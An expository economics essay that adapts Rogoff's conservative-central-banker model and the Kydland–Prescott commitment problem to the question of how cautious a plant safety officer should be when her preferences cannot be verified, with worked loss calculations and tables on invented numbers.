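# Delegating safety decisions to a more cautious officer whose preferences cannot be verified

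## The appointment problem and a model of it

Companies, hospitals and public bodies whose work can injure people often give safety decisions to a designated officer rather than to the managers responsible for output. Economists call this delegation. The organisation, called the principal, hands a decision to the officer, called the agent, whose own preferences then affect the result. Economists developed much of the theory by studying central banks, to which governments delegate control of inflation. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society does. The same reasoning may hold for safety, provided the organisation can tell what kind of officer it has appointed.

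A chemical plant, for example, might require each unit to shut down for inspection after a fixed number of hours, but let production teams request a waiver when a shutdown would come at a bad moment. Management wants to appoint an officer to decide on these requests who is at least as wary of accidents as it is. But every candidate says at interview that safety comes first, and her record reflects her former employers' rules and pressures as well as her own views, so management cannot tell how much lost output she would accept to avoid a given amount of harm. That rate of exchange is her caution weight, w; the organisation's own is ω. The appointment problem is whether management should appoint her, and on what terms.

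### What "unverifiable" can mean

Nobody can verify the officer's caution, which may mean that even management does not know her weight. Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty*, regards this as the realistic case. Standard models of monetary delegation assume that the government knows the central banker's preferences at the time of appointment, which Muscatelli calls a strong assumption. In his model, the government draws the central banker at random from the population. It knows the average weight but cannot observe the error term, η, by which the appointee's weight differs from that average. In the officer's case, η is the hidden component of her weight.

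Management may know the officer well after fifteen years on the same site, while the production teams do not. The teams' uncertainty still makes her less effective, because a strict officer's usefulness depends largely on what other people expect of her. Muscatelli attributes German scepticism about European monetary union to similar uncertainty about how the future European Central Bank would behave. Apart from any doubts about her character, the teams may also suspect that management has privately told her to be lenient.

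Even if everyone on the site knows the officer's caution weight, no contract can depend on it, because nobody could prove it to a court. Economists call such a fact "observable", meaning that the parties can see it for themselves, but "unverifiable". A clause that halves her bonus if the weight falls below 2 is useless even if everyone agrees that it has. Oliver Hart helped to build a theory of incomplete contracts around gaps like this one, and he recalls in his Nobel lecture how he came to ask what the limits of contracts are. Muscatelli argues that contracts that vary with circumstances are difficult to write in practice, and that contracts that vary with a named person's preferences are even more difficult.

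Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that the gap between what is observable and what is verifiable is narrower than it looks. According to the economics blog antidismal (2012), they argue that two parties who both know a fact can write into their contract a game in which each does best by reporting it truthfully, so that a third party can use the fact. Whether or not such games work in practice, they require both sides to know the officer's weight already, so management cannot use them if it doesn't know that weight.

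### Caution weight, risk aversion and Brainard caution

A caution weight measures how much a person minds harm relative to lost output. It would matter even if every waiver had a predictable effect. Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in possible outcomes. Suppose one waiver will certainly cause ten minor burns over a year, while another has a one-in-ten chance of causing a hundred and otherwise causes none. The expected number is ten in both cases. An officer with a large caution weight and no risk aversion objects strongly and equally to both. A risk-averse officer prefers the certain ten, though she may care little about burns.

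Risk aversion can make an officer lenient. If she dislikes swings in output, she will grant waivers in bad months to keep production steady. The model below does not fully separate caution from risk aversion, because the loss squares its terms, so a larger weight increases the dislike of both average leniency and variation in leniency. A richer model would give the average and the variation separate weights.

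The economist William Brainard described another kind of caution in 1967, in which a decision-maker acts less because she is unsure how strongly her action will work. The Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) explains that the more she uses an unreliable instrument, the more the result varies, so she does better to accept a small average miss in exchange for fewer large ones. Suppose the officer wants to lower a vapour concentration by 10 units, and each unit of extra ventilation lowers it by 1 on average, with a variance of ¼. If she sets ventilation at A, her expected squared miss is (A − 10)² + ¼A², which is smallest at A = 8. If she were unsure only about the starting concentration, she would work from her best estimate of it and set A = 10. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* similarly defines a cautious policy-maker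 as one who responds less in total to a disturbance than she would if the uncertainty were purely additive, that is, unrelated to the size of her action.

Brainard caution can therefore lead an officer to do less about a hazard, whereas a larger caution weight would lead her to do more. Confusing the two could harm an organisation that advertises only for somebody cautious. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) showed that Brainard caution can backfire on a central bank once other people anticipate it. When a shock pushes inflation below target and firms foresee a timid cut in interest rates, they expect lower inflation, which lowers inflation further. The bank can end up making the large cut it had been reluctant to make, with inflation even further from the target. The paper's remedy is similar in spirit to Rogoff's but selects for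 a different trait. Society should appoint a central banker who worries less than it does about uncertain effects. The model is stylised, and the Banque de France concedes that it cannot put a figure on the harm.

### Whose harm counts

The officer's decisions also affect contractors, neighbours and others who had no part in appointing her, but the model judges every arrangement by the organisation's own loss, with the organisation's weight ω. Similarly, in his work on monetary policy, Muscatelli does not distinguish between the government's objectives and society's, and he uses the median voter's weight where people disagree about inflation.

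This simplification is tolerable for an elected government. It is much harder to justify for a chemical plant, whose neighbours have no vote on the management. If the neighbours bear most of the harm, they may reasonably think ω far too low, and an officer who is too strict by the management's standard could suit them very well. Showing that the organisation gains from an appointment therefore does not show that the appointment goes far enough for the neighbours, which depends on their own weight.

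### The commitment problem

An argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives an organisation a reason to appoint an officer stricter than itself, instead of appointing someone who shares its views or deciding on the waivers itself. One of the paper's examples concerns safety. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People would not settle on the plain if they were sure that the government would never build the levees. But they know it will build them once there are houses to protect, so they settle, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

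An announcement does not help. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains why. People first make decisions that depend on what they expect the government to do later. Once those decisions are in the past, the government chooses what is best from then on and no longer has any reason to consider how expectations of its choice influenced them. People can work this out in advance, so they discount the promise. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which uses the example of flood victims who want a bailout, calls such promises cheap talk.

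Nobody in the story is foolish or acting in bad faith. Kydland and Prescott assume an agreed social objective and a policy-maker who considers the whole future. The difficulty arises because nothing makes the later decision-maker count the effect of her expected conduct on what people do now. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* finds the same difficulty in prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks from taking excessive risks.

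The plant's production teams plan before each month begins. If they expect strict enforcement, they stock spare parts, arrange cover and leave room for inspections. This takes effort, and teams that expect waivers will do less of it. If the teams have planned carefully, an unexpected waiver raises output because the unit runs through hours that the plan had set aside. Management is therefore tempted to grant one. But the teams know this, so they plan on waivers from the start. The waivers then only make up for the skipped preparation and add nothing to output, while the plant runs with more risk than management would have chosen if it could have committed in advance.

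### The running model

The standard monetary model, which Muscatelli sets out compactly, turns this story into two equations. The plant version changes the names and keeps the algebra. Output depends on leniency only so far as the leniency comes as a surprise:

y = l − lᵉ + ε

The organisation wants to keep the following loss as small as possible:

½[(y − T)² + ωl²]

| Symbol | In the plant | In the monetary original | Value |
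|---|---|---|---|
| l | Leniency: the amount of waivers granted, counted from the rule book's standard | Inflation | Chosen each period |
| lᵉ | Leniency that the teams expect when they plan | Expected inflation, on which workers base their wages | The correct average forecast |
| y | Output, counted from what the plant attains on average | Output, counted from its natural level | Follows from the rest |
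| ε | Shock to output, such as a late delivery or a good run | Supply shock | Mean 0, variance σ² = 4 |
| T | Output target | Output target above the natural level | 1 |
| ω | The organisation's caution weight | Society's weight on inflation | 1 |
| w | The officer's caution weight | The central banker's weight on inflation | Depends on the appointment |

The teams form lᵉ and fix their plans, then the shock arrives, and then the decision-maker, who can see the shock, chooses l. One can argue for letting her use judgement because the teams did not know the shock when they planned. The target T is above zero because management wants more output than the plant can attain on average, perhaps because head office rewards volume. The numbers are not taken from an actual plant.

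In a month with no shock, if the teams expect no leniency and get none, output is 0 and the loss is ½(0 − 1)² = 0.50. But if management decides for itself after the teams have made their plans, it can lower the loss to 0.25 by choosing l = ½. The teams can foresee that. If they expect ½, however, management's best choice is ¾, and if they expect ¾, it is ⅞. The process settles only at l = 1, where management's best choice is what the teams expect. Output is again 0, as it would be without waivers, but the loss has risen to 1.00.

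With shocks the calculation is the same in form. For given plans, the leniency that minimises the loss is l = (lᵉ + T − ε)/(1 + ω). The teams' forecast must be right on average, which requires lᵉ = T/ω, and so management ends up following the rule

l = T/ω − ε/(1 + ω), or l = 1 − ε/2 at the fixed numbers.

The first part is the leniency that everyone expects, and it gains nothing. The second part is useful because management grants more waivers when a bad shock has cut output and fewer when things go well, which halves the effect of each shock. If management could bind itself in advance, it would drop the first part and keep the second, giving l = −ε/2. With these numbers, Muscatelli's formulas give an expected loss of 2.00 without commitment and 1.50 with it, so the commitment problem adds 0.50 to the organisation's expected loss.

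A flat ban on waivers also removes the wasted leniency, but it prevents any response to shocks. With l always at zero, the expected loss is 2.50, which is higher than when management has discretion. Appointing an officer is a possible compromise between a ban and management's discretion. Once in post, she follows the same rule as management, with her own w in place of ω.

### Limits of the translation

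The plant version is an illustration, and it depends on the teams planning around what they expect the decision-maker to do. In Kydland and Prescott's general case, the problem disappears if expected policy has no effect on what people do beforehand, or if changes in what they do beforehand make no difference to the objective. Some safety decisions plainly meet this condition. The hazard may come from corroding steel, which expectations don't affect, or from visiting crews who have never heard of the officer.

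If lᵉ stays at zero whatever anyone does, management deciding for itself has an expected loss of 1.25, which is the lowest it can achieve. An officer with a weight of 2 would raise the loss to 1.39, and a stricter one would raise it further. By its own standard, the organisation gains nothing from appointing anyone more cautious, though outsiders who bear the harm may see it differently.

Other features of the monetary model also fit a plant imperfectly. The squared term penalises being stricter than the rule book as much as being more lenient. There is some reason to penalise strictness, since needless shutdowns and restarts carry their own dangers, but the exact symmetry is there for convenience. Harm in the model also rises smoothly with leniency, whereas a real plant may grant a hundred waivers without incident and have a serious accident after the next. The assumption that the teams'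 lost preparation cancels expected leniency one for one is a guess about their behaviour. Finally, Muscatelli treats each period as a single game and excludes reputation, while a management that decides on waivers every month for years might gain a reputation for strictness without appointing anybody.

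## Deciding whether to appoint someone more cautious, and by how much

Suppose for now that management and the production teams both know every candidate's caution weight. The natural choice is then the candidate whose weight equals management's. This follows what economists call the ally principle, that a principal should delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own, or give that agent the most discretion. Rogoff's argument against it holds only under certain conditions.

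All the figures for the plant below are arithmetic on its invented values and come from no published study.

### Where the ally principle holds

The principle holds when the officer contributes only information. Suppose that the output target T is zero, so that management has no temptation to grant surprise waivers, and that only the officer sees the month's shock. She grants l = −ε/(1 + w), and management's expected loss is

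½σ²(w² + ω)/(1 + w)²,

which is smallest at w = ω. With ω = 1 and σ² = 4, an officer who shares management's weight gives a loss of 1.00. An officer with a weight of 2 responds too little to each shock, and one with a weight of ½ responds too much. Either raises the loss to 1.11. Both are still better than having nobody respond, which costs 2.00. Management gains from almost any informed officer, but it gains most from one who agrees with it.

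*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) traces one version of the principle to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, a better-aligned agent should receive more discretion, as long as the permitted decisions form an unbroken range. The result depends on the reason for delegating. In the paper's own model, a proposer offers a menu of options to somebody who can veto all of them. He gives her a choice because he fears a veto, not because her expertise is useful to him, and the more likely she is to agree with him, the less choice he offers. A plant that consults its safety officer only because she could block a project is in a similar position.

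Some field evidence also supports the usual view. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that human-resources managers' biased preferences can make their hiring decisions worse.

The principle can fail when the officer's preferences affect more than how she uses the information she has. They may change what the teams expect of her, or how thoroughly she investigates a hazard. They may also lead to decisions that better serve people outside the plant, whose interests management leaves out when it decides how much weight to give safety.

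### What strictness gains and what it costs

Now put the output target back to 1, which restores the commitment problem. An officer with weight w follows management's rule with her own weight in place of ω:

l = T/w − ε/(1 + w).

The teams expect the first part, T/w, so only the second part affects output, and y = wε/(1 + w). A stricter officer grants less leniency on average, but she lets more of each shock through to output.

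Management judges the result by its own weight, ω. The expected value of (y − T)² is T² + σ²w²/(1 + w)², and the expected value of l² is T²/w² + σ²/(1 + w)². Management's expected loss is therefore

½[T² + ωT²/w² + σ²(w² + ω)/(1 + w)²].

The officer has no influence on T², the cost of wanting more output than the plant can attain. The term ωT²/w² is the cost of the leniency that everyone expects, and it shrinks as she becomes stricter. The remaining term is the cost of the shocks. It is the same expression as in the case with no output target, so it is smallest when she shares management's weight. Differentiating the loss with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best officer:

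σ²(w − ω)/(1 + w)³ = ωT²/w³.

The left side is the added loss from a slightly worse response to shocks, and the right side is the reduction in loss from slightly less expected leniency. At w = ω the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so management gains by appointing someone slightly stricter. Rogoff proved this with an envelope theorem, which relies on the fact that a small step away from a minimum barely increases the loss. An officer who shares management's weight already responds to shocks in the best way, so a slightly stricter officer responds almost as well, and the loss from expected leniency falls by more than enough to make up the difference. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.1 reduces the loss from expected leniency by 0.087 and increases the loss from the response to shocks by 0.002.

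Multiplying both sides by w³ shows why the best weight is finite. The right side becomes the constant ωT², while the left side becomes σ²(w − ω)(w/(1 + w))³, which rises without limit as w grows. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one weight, which is finite and above ω. Making an already very strict officer stricter removes almost no expected leniency, but it still weakens her response to shocks.

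| Officer's weight | Average leniency | Part of each shock offset | Management's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as management deciding) | 1.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1.9 (the best weight) | 0.53 | 34% | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 25% | 1.81 |
| 5.6 | 0.18 | 15% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9% | 2.17 |
| Never grants a waiver | 0 | 0% | 2.50 |
| Full commitment, for comparison | 0 | 50% | 1.50 |

Appointing the best officer eliminates about half of the 0.50 loss from the commitment problem. Management's loss from expected leniency falls by 0.36, while the officer's weaker response to shocks adds just under 0.10. If the officer's weight is above about 5.6, management would do better to decide for itself.

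The best officer improves the average outcome, but some months turn out worse than if management had decided for itself. Suppose a late delivery causes a shock of −2. Management would grant leniency of 2.00, and output would fall by 1.00. The best officer grants 1.22, and output falls by 1.31. The teams have already made their plans by then, so management would gain by overruling her, and the appointment works only if management can't easily do so.

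Rogoff (2021) argues in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, a look back at his earlier paper, that any realistic model has a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. His example of excessive strictness is Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee the changes in payment systems that would make the demand for money very unstable. A permanent ban on waivers carries a similar risk for the plant, because it would still apply if new equipment made the old inspection interval pointless.

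Other economists, notably John Taylor and Lars Svensson, later argued that a central bank with the right rule need not face much of a trade-off. Rogoff replies that the 2008 financial crisis showed the need for an escape clause. He is defending his own result, but his point about unforeseen events applies equally to a plant.

### Larger shocks and weaker temptation

The best weight depends on how large the shocks are compared with the temptation to grant waivers. With ω and T fixed at 1, it changes with the variance of the shocks as follows:

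| Variance of shocks, σ² | Loss if management decides | Best weight | Loss with the best officer | Loss under a flat ban | Weight above which the appointment does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 1.00 | None |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 5.00 | 1.3 | 4.86 | 8.50 | 1.8 |

When shocks are large, the officer's response to them is valuable, and management should appoint someone whose view is close to its own. At a variance of 16, the officer who was ideal at a variance of 4 would leave management slightly worse off than if it had appointed nobody. When shocks are small, losing that response does little harm. Below a variance of 2, even a flat ban is better than letting management decide, so any officer stricter than management is worth appointing, however strict.

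In this model, a plant with erratic operations needs a milder officer. The variance σ² measures disturbances to output, such as late deliveries, rather than how dangerous the plant is. A dangerous plant with steady output would have a large ω and a small σ², and both would call for a strict officer.

Lowering the output target T has the same effect on the best weight as raising the variance σ², because the two affect it only through the ratio of σ² to T². Halving T is equivalent to quadrupling σ², and lowers the best weight to about 1.3. As T falls to zero, the best weight falls to ω and the ally principle holds again.

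Hughes Hallett and Proske, in *Conservative Central Banks*, used Rogoff's model to calculate how conservative central bankers should be in a range of developing and OECD countries. They found that the best degree of conservatism was almost twice what society would have chosen. Countries with more volatile output should still choose a central banker more averse to inflation than society is, but less averse than stable developed economies need. The plant's values are invented, so the similarity between their figure and the plant's 1.9 is a coincidence, but volatility has the same effect in both cases.

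Before relying on this argument, management should check that it has the commitment problem. It could look at whether teams keep more spare parts and arrange more cover when they expect fewer waivers. It could also consider, before the teams plan, how much leniency it would like to grant over the coming year, and compare that with what it granted last year. If the teams' preparation never changes, or if management is content with the average leniency it grants, it would need some reason other than the commitment problem to appoint somebody stricter.

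### Does the gain survive other instruments?

Management could leave the officer's weight alone and offset expected leniency in another way, such as charging her a fixed penalty for each waiver. If the penalty cancelled all of T/w, a stricter officer would seem to have nothing left to correct, but *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) showed that a conservative appointee can still be desirable even when the government can combine a contract with inflation and employment targets. In the paper's model, wage setters receive some news of the supply shock before signing contracts, so the inflation bias changes with the news.

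A simplified version for the plant shows why this matters. Split the shock into a part n, which the teams learn before they plan, and a part u, which they don't. The officer's rule becomes

l = (T − n)/w − u/(1 + w).

When the teams hear that a delivery will be late, they plan on extra waivers, so the waivers have no effect on output. A fixed penalty can cancel T/w, which is the same every month, but not n/w, which changes with the news. A larger caution weight reduces n/w. Once the penalty has removed the average leniency, the best weight again satisfies Rogoff's condition, with the variance of u replacing σ² on the left and the variance of n replacing T² on the right. If n has a variance of 1 and u a variance of 3, the best weight is about 2.1, and appointing an officer with that weight lowers the loss from 2.25 to 1.96.

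A penalty that changed with each month's news could replace a conservative appointment, so Herrendorf and Lockwood limit their claim to cases where the government cannot make the terms of delegation depend fully on circumstances. They called the appointment optimal in their working paper, *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* (1996), but in the published article they say only that it can be desirable.

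### How much the lack of commitment may cost

How much is gained by appointing someone more cautious depends on how severe the commitment problem is. Rogoff returned to this question with three co-authors (Afrouzi, Halac et al., 2024), asking whether central banks have solved the problem as thoroughly as most economists believe. Political pressure for inflation may simply have been unusually weak for a few decades.

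In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2025) estimate the welfare loss when a central bank shares society's preferences but cannot commit to future policy. Their bank maximises social welfare at every date. Because firms in the model change their prices at irregular intervals, inflation makes prices diverge, and too much labour goes into producing whichever goods happen to be cheap. Starting from 2 per cent inflation, the economists impose a permanent increase in labour-market distortions just large enough to raise long-run inflation to 6 per cent. The welfare loss is equivalent to about 0.5 per cent of consumption. If the bank can commit to a 2 per cent target, the same shock causes almost no loss.

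The increase in distortions is tiny, equivalent to raising a payroll tax from −14.27 to −14.23 per cent, so small changes in temptation have large effects in this model. The economists explain that these effects would be smaller, and commitment less valuable, if higher inflation did more to raise labour's share of income in the long run. The model also has no recurring shocks, so the bank has little reason to want flexibility. The 0.5 per cent comes from a comparison with a bank that keeps to a target, so it measures the value of commitment, not how much of that value a conservative appointment would recover. Martínez-Bruera (2026) addresses that question more directly with a model in which the public learns about the bank's commitment from its actions. In that model, Rogoff's central banker comes close to the best policy.

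The appointment can also help with other commitment problems. *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* (Nakata and Schmidt, 2014) studies a central bank that sometimes cannot cut interest rates any further. Because people foresee those episodes, inflation stays below target even in normal times. A conservative central banker raises inflation towards the target and improves welfare. Strictness in these models means trying to avoid misses both above and below the target, just as the plant's officer treats departures from the rule book in either direction as costly.

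Other people may also react to the appointment in ways that the plant's equations leave out. *Central Bank Credibility and Fiscal Responsibility* (Schreger, Yared and Zaratiegui, 2024) models a government that decides how much to borrow while a separate central bank controls inflation. Making the bank a little stricter reduces borrowing if the bank is already strict, but increases borrowing if it is lenient, because the government can then carry more debt. Similarly, production managers might cut the maintenance budget because they trust a new officer to catch any resulting problems.

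Henckel (2009) finds another limit when each wage setter is large enough to influence the outcome. The central banker's preferences then affect the wages they demand, and choosing the best degree of conservatism no longer achieves the second-best outcome. One dominant production team might cause the same problem at the plant.

### An officer who investigates more

So far we have assumed that the officer gets her information without any effort. In practice somebody has to open the pump and look inside, and an officer who is already sure of the answer may not bother. Ilinov and colleagues analyse this situation, where the principal and the agent both want the correct decision but start with different opinions about what it is, and the agent has to do all the work of finding out.

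In the simplest example, a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the officer can learn the truth with a fixed amount of effort. Suppose management is 90 per cent sure that a unit can safely keep running, and checking would take the officer time and trouble equal to 0.2 on the same scale. If she is also 90 per cent sure, a check improves her expected result by only 0.1, so she doesn't make it. If she is 75 per cent sure, a check improves it by 0.25, so she does. Management then gets the right decision every time without bearing any of the effort, where it would otherwise have expected one decision in ten to be wrong.

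In this example, management can never do better than to choose the officer with no prior leaning at all. The full model lets the officer choose how much to learn and about which possibility. She looks hardest at whatever she already thinks likely, so her opinion slants her findings and her decisions. Management therefore wants somebody who leans its own way, but less strongly. If management gives the likelier possibility a probability of p, the best officer gives it

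√p/(√p + √(1 − p)).

If management gives a possibility a 70 per cent chance, the best officer gives it about 60 per cent, and if management gives it 90 per cent, she gives it 75. The formula for choosing her does not include the cost of information. If management gives the possibility 70 per cent and the officer gives it only 15 to 25 per cent, she investigates, but her decisions are so slanted that management would do better to act on its own opinion.

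Being less sure is different from being more cautious, though either can lead an officer to investigate. Ilinov and colleagues show that an officer who shares management's beliefs but leans towards one of the actions can be just as useful, provided that everyone's basic aim is to match the action to the facts. When management expects units to be safe, the useful lean is towards shutting them down. Caution has a similar effect in the simple example. An officer who minds a missed hazard three times as much as a needless shutdown, and is 90 per cent sure the unit is safe, expects a loss of 0.3 if she lets it run unchecked, so she will accept a loss of 0.2 to investigate. But when management already leans towards a shutdown, the same reasoning favours an officer who is more reluctant than management to order one.

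This reason for departing from the ally principle applies only if the officer has to put her own effort into finding the facts, and not if sensors report everything automatically. It applies even if she doesn't make the final decision, because Ilinov and colleagues get the same result when the agent only makes a recommendation. Rogoff's argument does require her to make the final decision, because if management kept the final say over waivers, the teams would base their plans on management's weight and ignore hers.

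Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks how strongly an employer should want an employee to react to evidence. An underconfident employee, in this sense, gives his own observations too little weight, though he need not start out less sure than his employer. In one example, the director of a nuclear power plant appoints a risk manager to decide how much to spend on reducing risk. The two agree when the danger is high, but when it is low, the manager would relax precautions further than the director wants. The manager's preferred level of precaution therefore varies more with the danger than the director's does, so the director does best with an underconfident manager, who reacts less to what he observes.

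Suppose the director wants precautions of 2 when the plant is sound and 10 when it is in danger, while the manager wants 0 and 10. The two conditions are equally likely, and the manager's private reading is right 80 per cent of the time. A manager who treats the reading as 80 per cent reliable chooses 2 after a good reading and 8 after a bad one, whereas the director would choose 3.6 and 8.4 given the same readings. A manager who treats it as only 74 per cent reliable chooses 2.6 and 7.4. Both choices are 1 below the director's, and the average squared gap between the manager's choices and the director's falls from 1.36 to 1.00.

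But this risk manager is laxer than his director. An officer who agrees with management when the danger is high, but keeps precautions high even when it is low, varies them too little. Espitia's result then favours an overconfident officer, because she reacts more strongly to what she sees. If an officer instead wants the same extra margin in every condition, her confidence should be accurate. An organisation that appoints someone for her strictness therefore has no general reason to want her to doubt her own readings.

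Espitia also finds that a director should not delegate to an extremely underconfident manager who is biased on average. Such a manager hardly uses his information, so the director loses little by deciding without him and avoids the bias. Like the work on investigation, this analysis assumes that the employer can observe the trait it is selecting for.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

If neighbours bear part of the harm and the plant does not compensate them, a weight that counted everyone affected would be higher than ω. An officer with that higher weight would be the public's ally rather than management's. Suppose the public's weight is 3 and, for simplicity, that the public values output as management does. When T is zero, so that there is no commitment problem, the interests of management and the public conflict directly. The public's best officer then has a weight of 3, and appointing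 her raises management's loss from 1.00 to 1.25.

With the commitment problem, the interests of management and the public are closer. At T = 1, the public's best officer has a weight of about 4.4, because the public also gains from an officer stricter than itself. This officer leaves management with a loss of 1.92, worse than the 1.73 it could have had but better than the 2.00 from deciding for itself. By the public's measure, the loss is 4.00 if management decides, 2.49 with the officer management would choose, and 2.11 with the officer the public would choose.

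Harm to neighbours is a separate reason for strictness only if the plant doesn't pay for all of it. If compensation, fines and insurance premiums already make the plant pay in full, ω includes the neighbours' losses and needs no correction. Otherwise, management has no reason of its own to go beyond 1.9, and someone who can set the terms of the appointment, such as a regulator, would have to require any further strictness.

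## Adjusting the choice when the officer's caution is unknown

Management usually knows more about the groups its candidates come from than about each candidate. Former government inspectors may be stricter on average than former production supervisors, but individual inspectors can differ considerably. Management can therefore recruit from a more or less cautious group, but it cannot select an officer with a weight of exactly 1.9.

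### An officer drawn from a pool

Muscatelli lets the hidden component, η, shift weight between the officer's two concerns. An officer from a pool with an average weight of w tries to minimise

½[(1 − η)(y − T)² + (w + η)l²].

If η is positive, the officer cares more about harm and less about output than is typical of her pool. Across the pool, η has mean zero and variance v. It is unrelated to the shock ε and stays between −w and 1 so that neither weight turns negative. The teams know w and v when they plan, but not η.

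Suppose that η is +½ or −½ with equal probability, so v = 0.25, and that management cannot tell which value applies to the officer it has hired. In a pool with an average weight of 1.9, half the officers weigh harm against output at 2.4 to 0.5, a relative weight of 4.8. The other half weigh it at 1.4 to 1.5, a relative weight of 0.93, so they are slightly more lenient than management.

Muscatelli derives his results with a penalty or an inflation target already in force. The version below is again arithmetic on the plant's invented values. It includes neither a penalty nor a target, and it assumes that v is the same in every pool.

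### What the uncertainty costs

For given plans, the officer chooses l = (1 − η)(lᵉ + T − ε)/(1 + w). Her two weights always add up to 1 + w, so the hidden component affects only the top of the fraction. Since it averages zero and is unrelated to the shock, the teams' correct forecast is still T/w. Putting that in gives

l = (1 − η)[T/w − ε/(1 + w)].

The officer thus grants 1 − η times the leniency that a typical member of her pool would grant. In the example, the strict officer grants half the typical amount and the lenient officer grants one and a half times the typical amount.

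The teams did not expect this difference, so it moves output by as much as it moves leniency. Management gives a weight of 1 to squared misses in output and ω to squared leniency, and each unexpected departure costs it on both counts. The addition to its expected loss is

½(1 + ω)v[T²/w² + σ²/(1 + w)²].

Adding this to the loss for an officer whose weight is known gives

½[T² + ω′T²/w² + σ²(w² + ω′)/(1 + w)²], where ω′ = ω + (1 + ω)v.

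This is the earlier formula with ω′ in place of ω. When management cannot see the officer's weight, it should choose a pool as if it minded harm more than it does. With ω = 1 and v = 0.25, the adjusted weight ω′ is 1.5. The same substitution applies to the condition for the best officer, so the best average weight is finite and lies above ω′.

| Variance of the hidden component, v | Adjusted weight, ω′ | Best average weight | Loss with the best pool | Loss if management keeps to 1.9 |
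|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.04 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

Recruiting from a stricter pool helps because the hidden component multiplies leniency, and stricter officers grant less of it. At v = 0.25, the uncertainty adds 0.19 to the loss if the average weight is 1.9, but 0.12 if it is 2.5. Stricter officers also respond less to shocks, however, so moving the average from 1.9 to 2.5 reduces the total loss by only about 0.04. Finding an officer known to have the best weight would reduce it by a further 0.15.

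The uncertainty also widens the disagreement between management and the neighbours. If the public's weight is 3, its adjusted weight at v = 0.25 is 4. The best average weight by the public's standard then rises from 4.4 to 5.6, while management would stop at 2.5.

Uncertainty about the officer's weight affects the choice even when management has no temptation to grant surprise waivers. Suppose T is zero and only the officer sees the shocks. The best officer with a known weight then shares management's weight of 1, but with v = 0.25, the best average weight is ω′, or 1.5. Uncertainty is thus a second reason to depart from the ally principle, one that doesn't depend on a commitment problem.

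### When management should keep the decision

If management decides on waivers itself, its expected loss is 2.00 whatever v is, because it knows its own weight. The gain from appointing an officer shrinks as v rises and disappears when v is about 0.55. If η took only two equally likely values, a pool with that v would contain officers with relative weights of about 1.5 and about 15. If management ignored the uncertainty and kept recruiting at an average of 1.9, the gain would disappear at a lower v, about 0.35.

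Appointing someone only slightly more cautious than management can also do harm when the officer's weight is uncertain. With a known weight, the appointment helped at any weight between 1 and 5.6. At v = 0.25, it helps only if the average weight is between about 1.6 and 5.0. An officer certain to share management's preferences would do no harm, but one drawn at random from a pool that agrees with management on average gives an expected loss of 2.50, no better than a flat ban on waivers.

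The break-even point depends heavily on how erratic output is. If the variance of the shocks is 16 instead of 4, delegation stops being worthwhile when v reaches only about 0.04, because there was little to gain in the first place and the hidden component distorts the response to every large shock. If the variance is 1, delegation is worthwhile however great the uncertainty, because management can recruit from an extremely strict pool, whose officers hardly ever grant waivers whatever their hidden components. The result is close to a flat ban, which already beats management's own discretion.

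Muscatelli reaches a similar conclusion for central banks. He finds that a government may do better to keep control of monetary policy if preferences vary widely, even with a well-designed penalty or inflation target in place. His model draws the central banker at random from the population, so this variation reflects how much people disagree about how bad inflation is relative to lost output. He suggests that this could explain why the desire for an independent central bank is stronger in countries with more consensus about inflation, and why many others had moved only partway toward independence by the late 1990s. These conjectures fit the model, but he does not test them.

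His second result is that a society able to sample from more or less conservative sections of the population would gain by leaning towards the conservative side. He starts from a pool that shares society's average weight and checks the effect of a small move, so the result shows which way to lean but not how far. The plant's arithmetic gives the same direction without any penalty or target.

### Uncertainty of other kinds

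In Muscatelli's specification, average leniency is T/w however large v is, because the sum of the two weights is fixed. This need not hold if management instead knows the average of the officers' relative weights. Suppose half the pool has a relative weight of 1 and half a weight of 3. An officer known to have a weight of 2 would offset a third of each shock, and the teams would expect leniency of 0.50. The two kinds of officer offset a half and a quarter. The lenient kind raises the average offset by more than the strict kind lowers it, so the average is 37.5 per cent and the teams expect leniency of 0.60.

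*Why Money Talks and Wealth Whispers* models this kind of uncertainty in a central bank as a shock to the banker's relative preference that the public cannot observe. Average inflation and its variance both rise with the variance of the shock, but the uncertainty may help to stabilise output, which may even raise welfare. In the plant example, the variance of output falls from 1.78 to 1.67 because the mixed pool responds more to shocks on average, but management's loss rises from 1.74 to 1.85. If officers' relative weights are 1 above or 1 below the pool's average, the best average is about 2.5, so the case for a stricter pool still holds under this specification.

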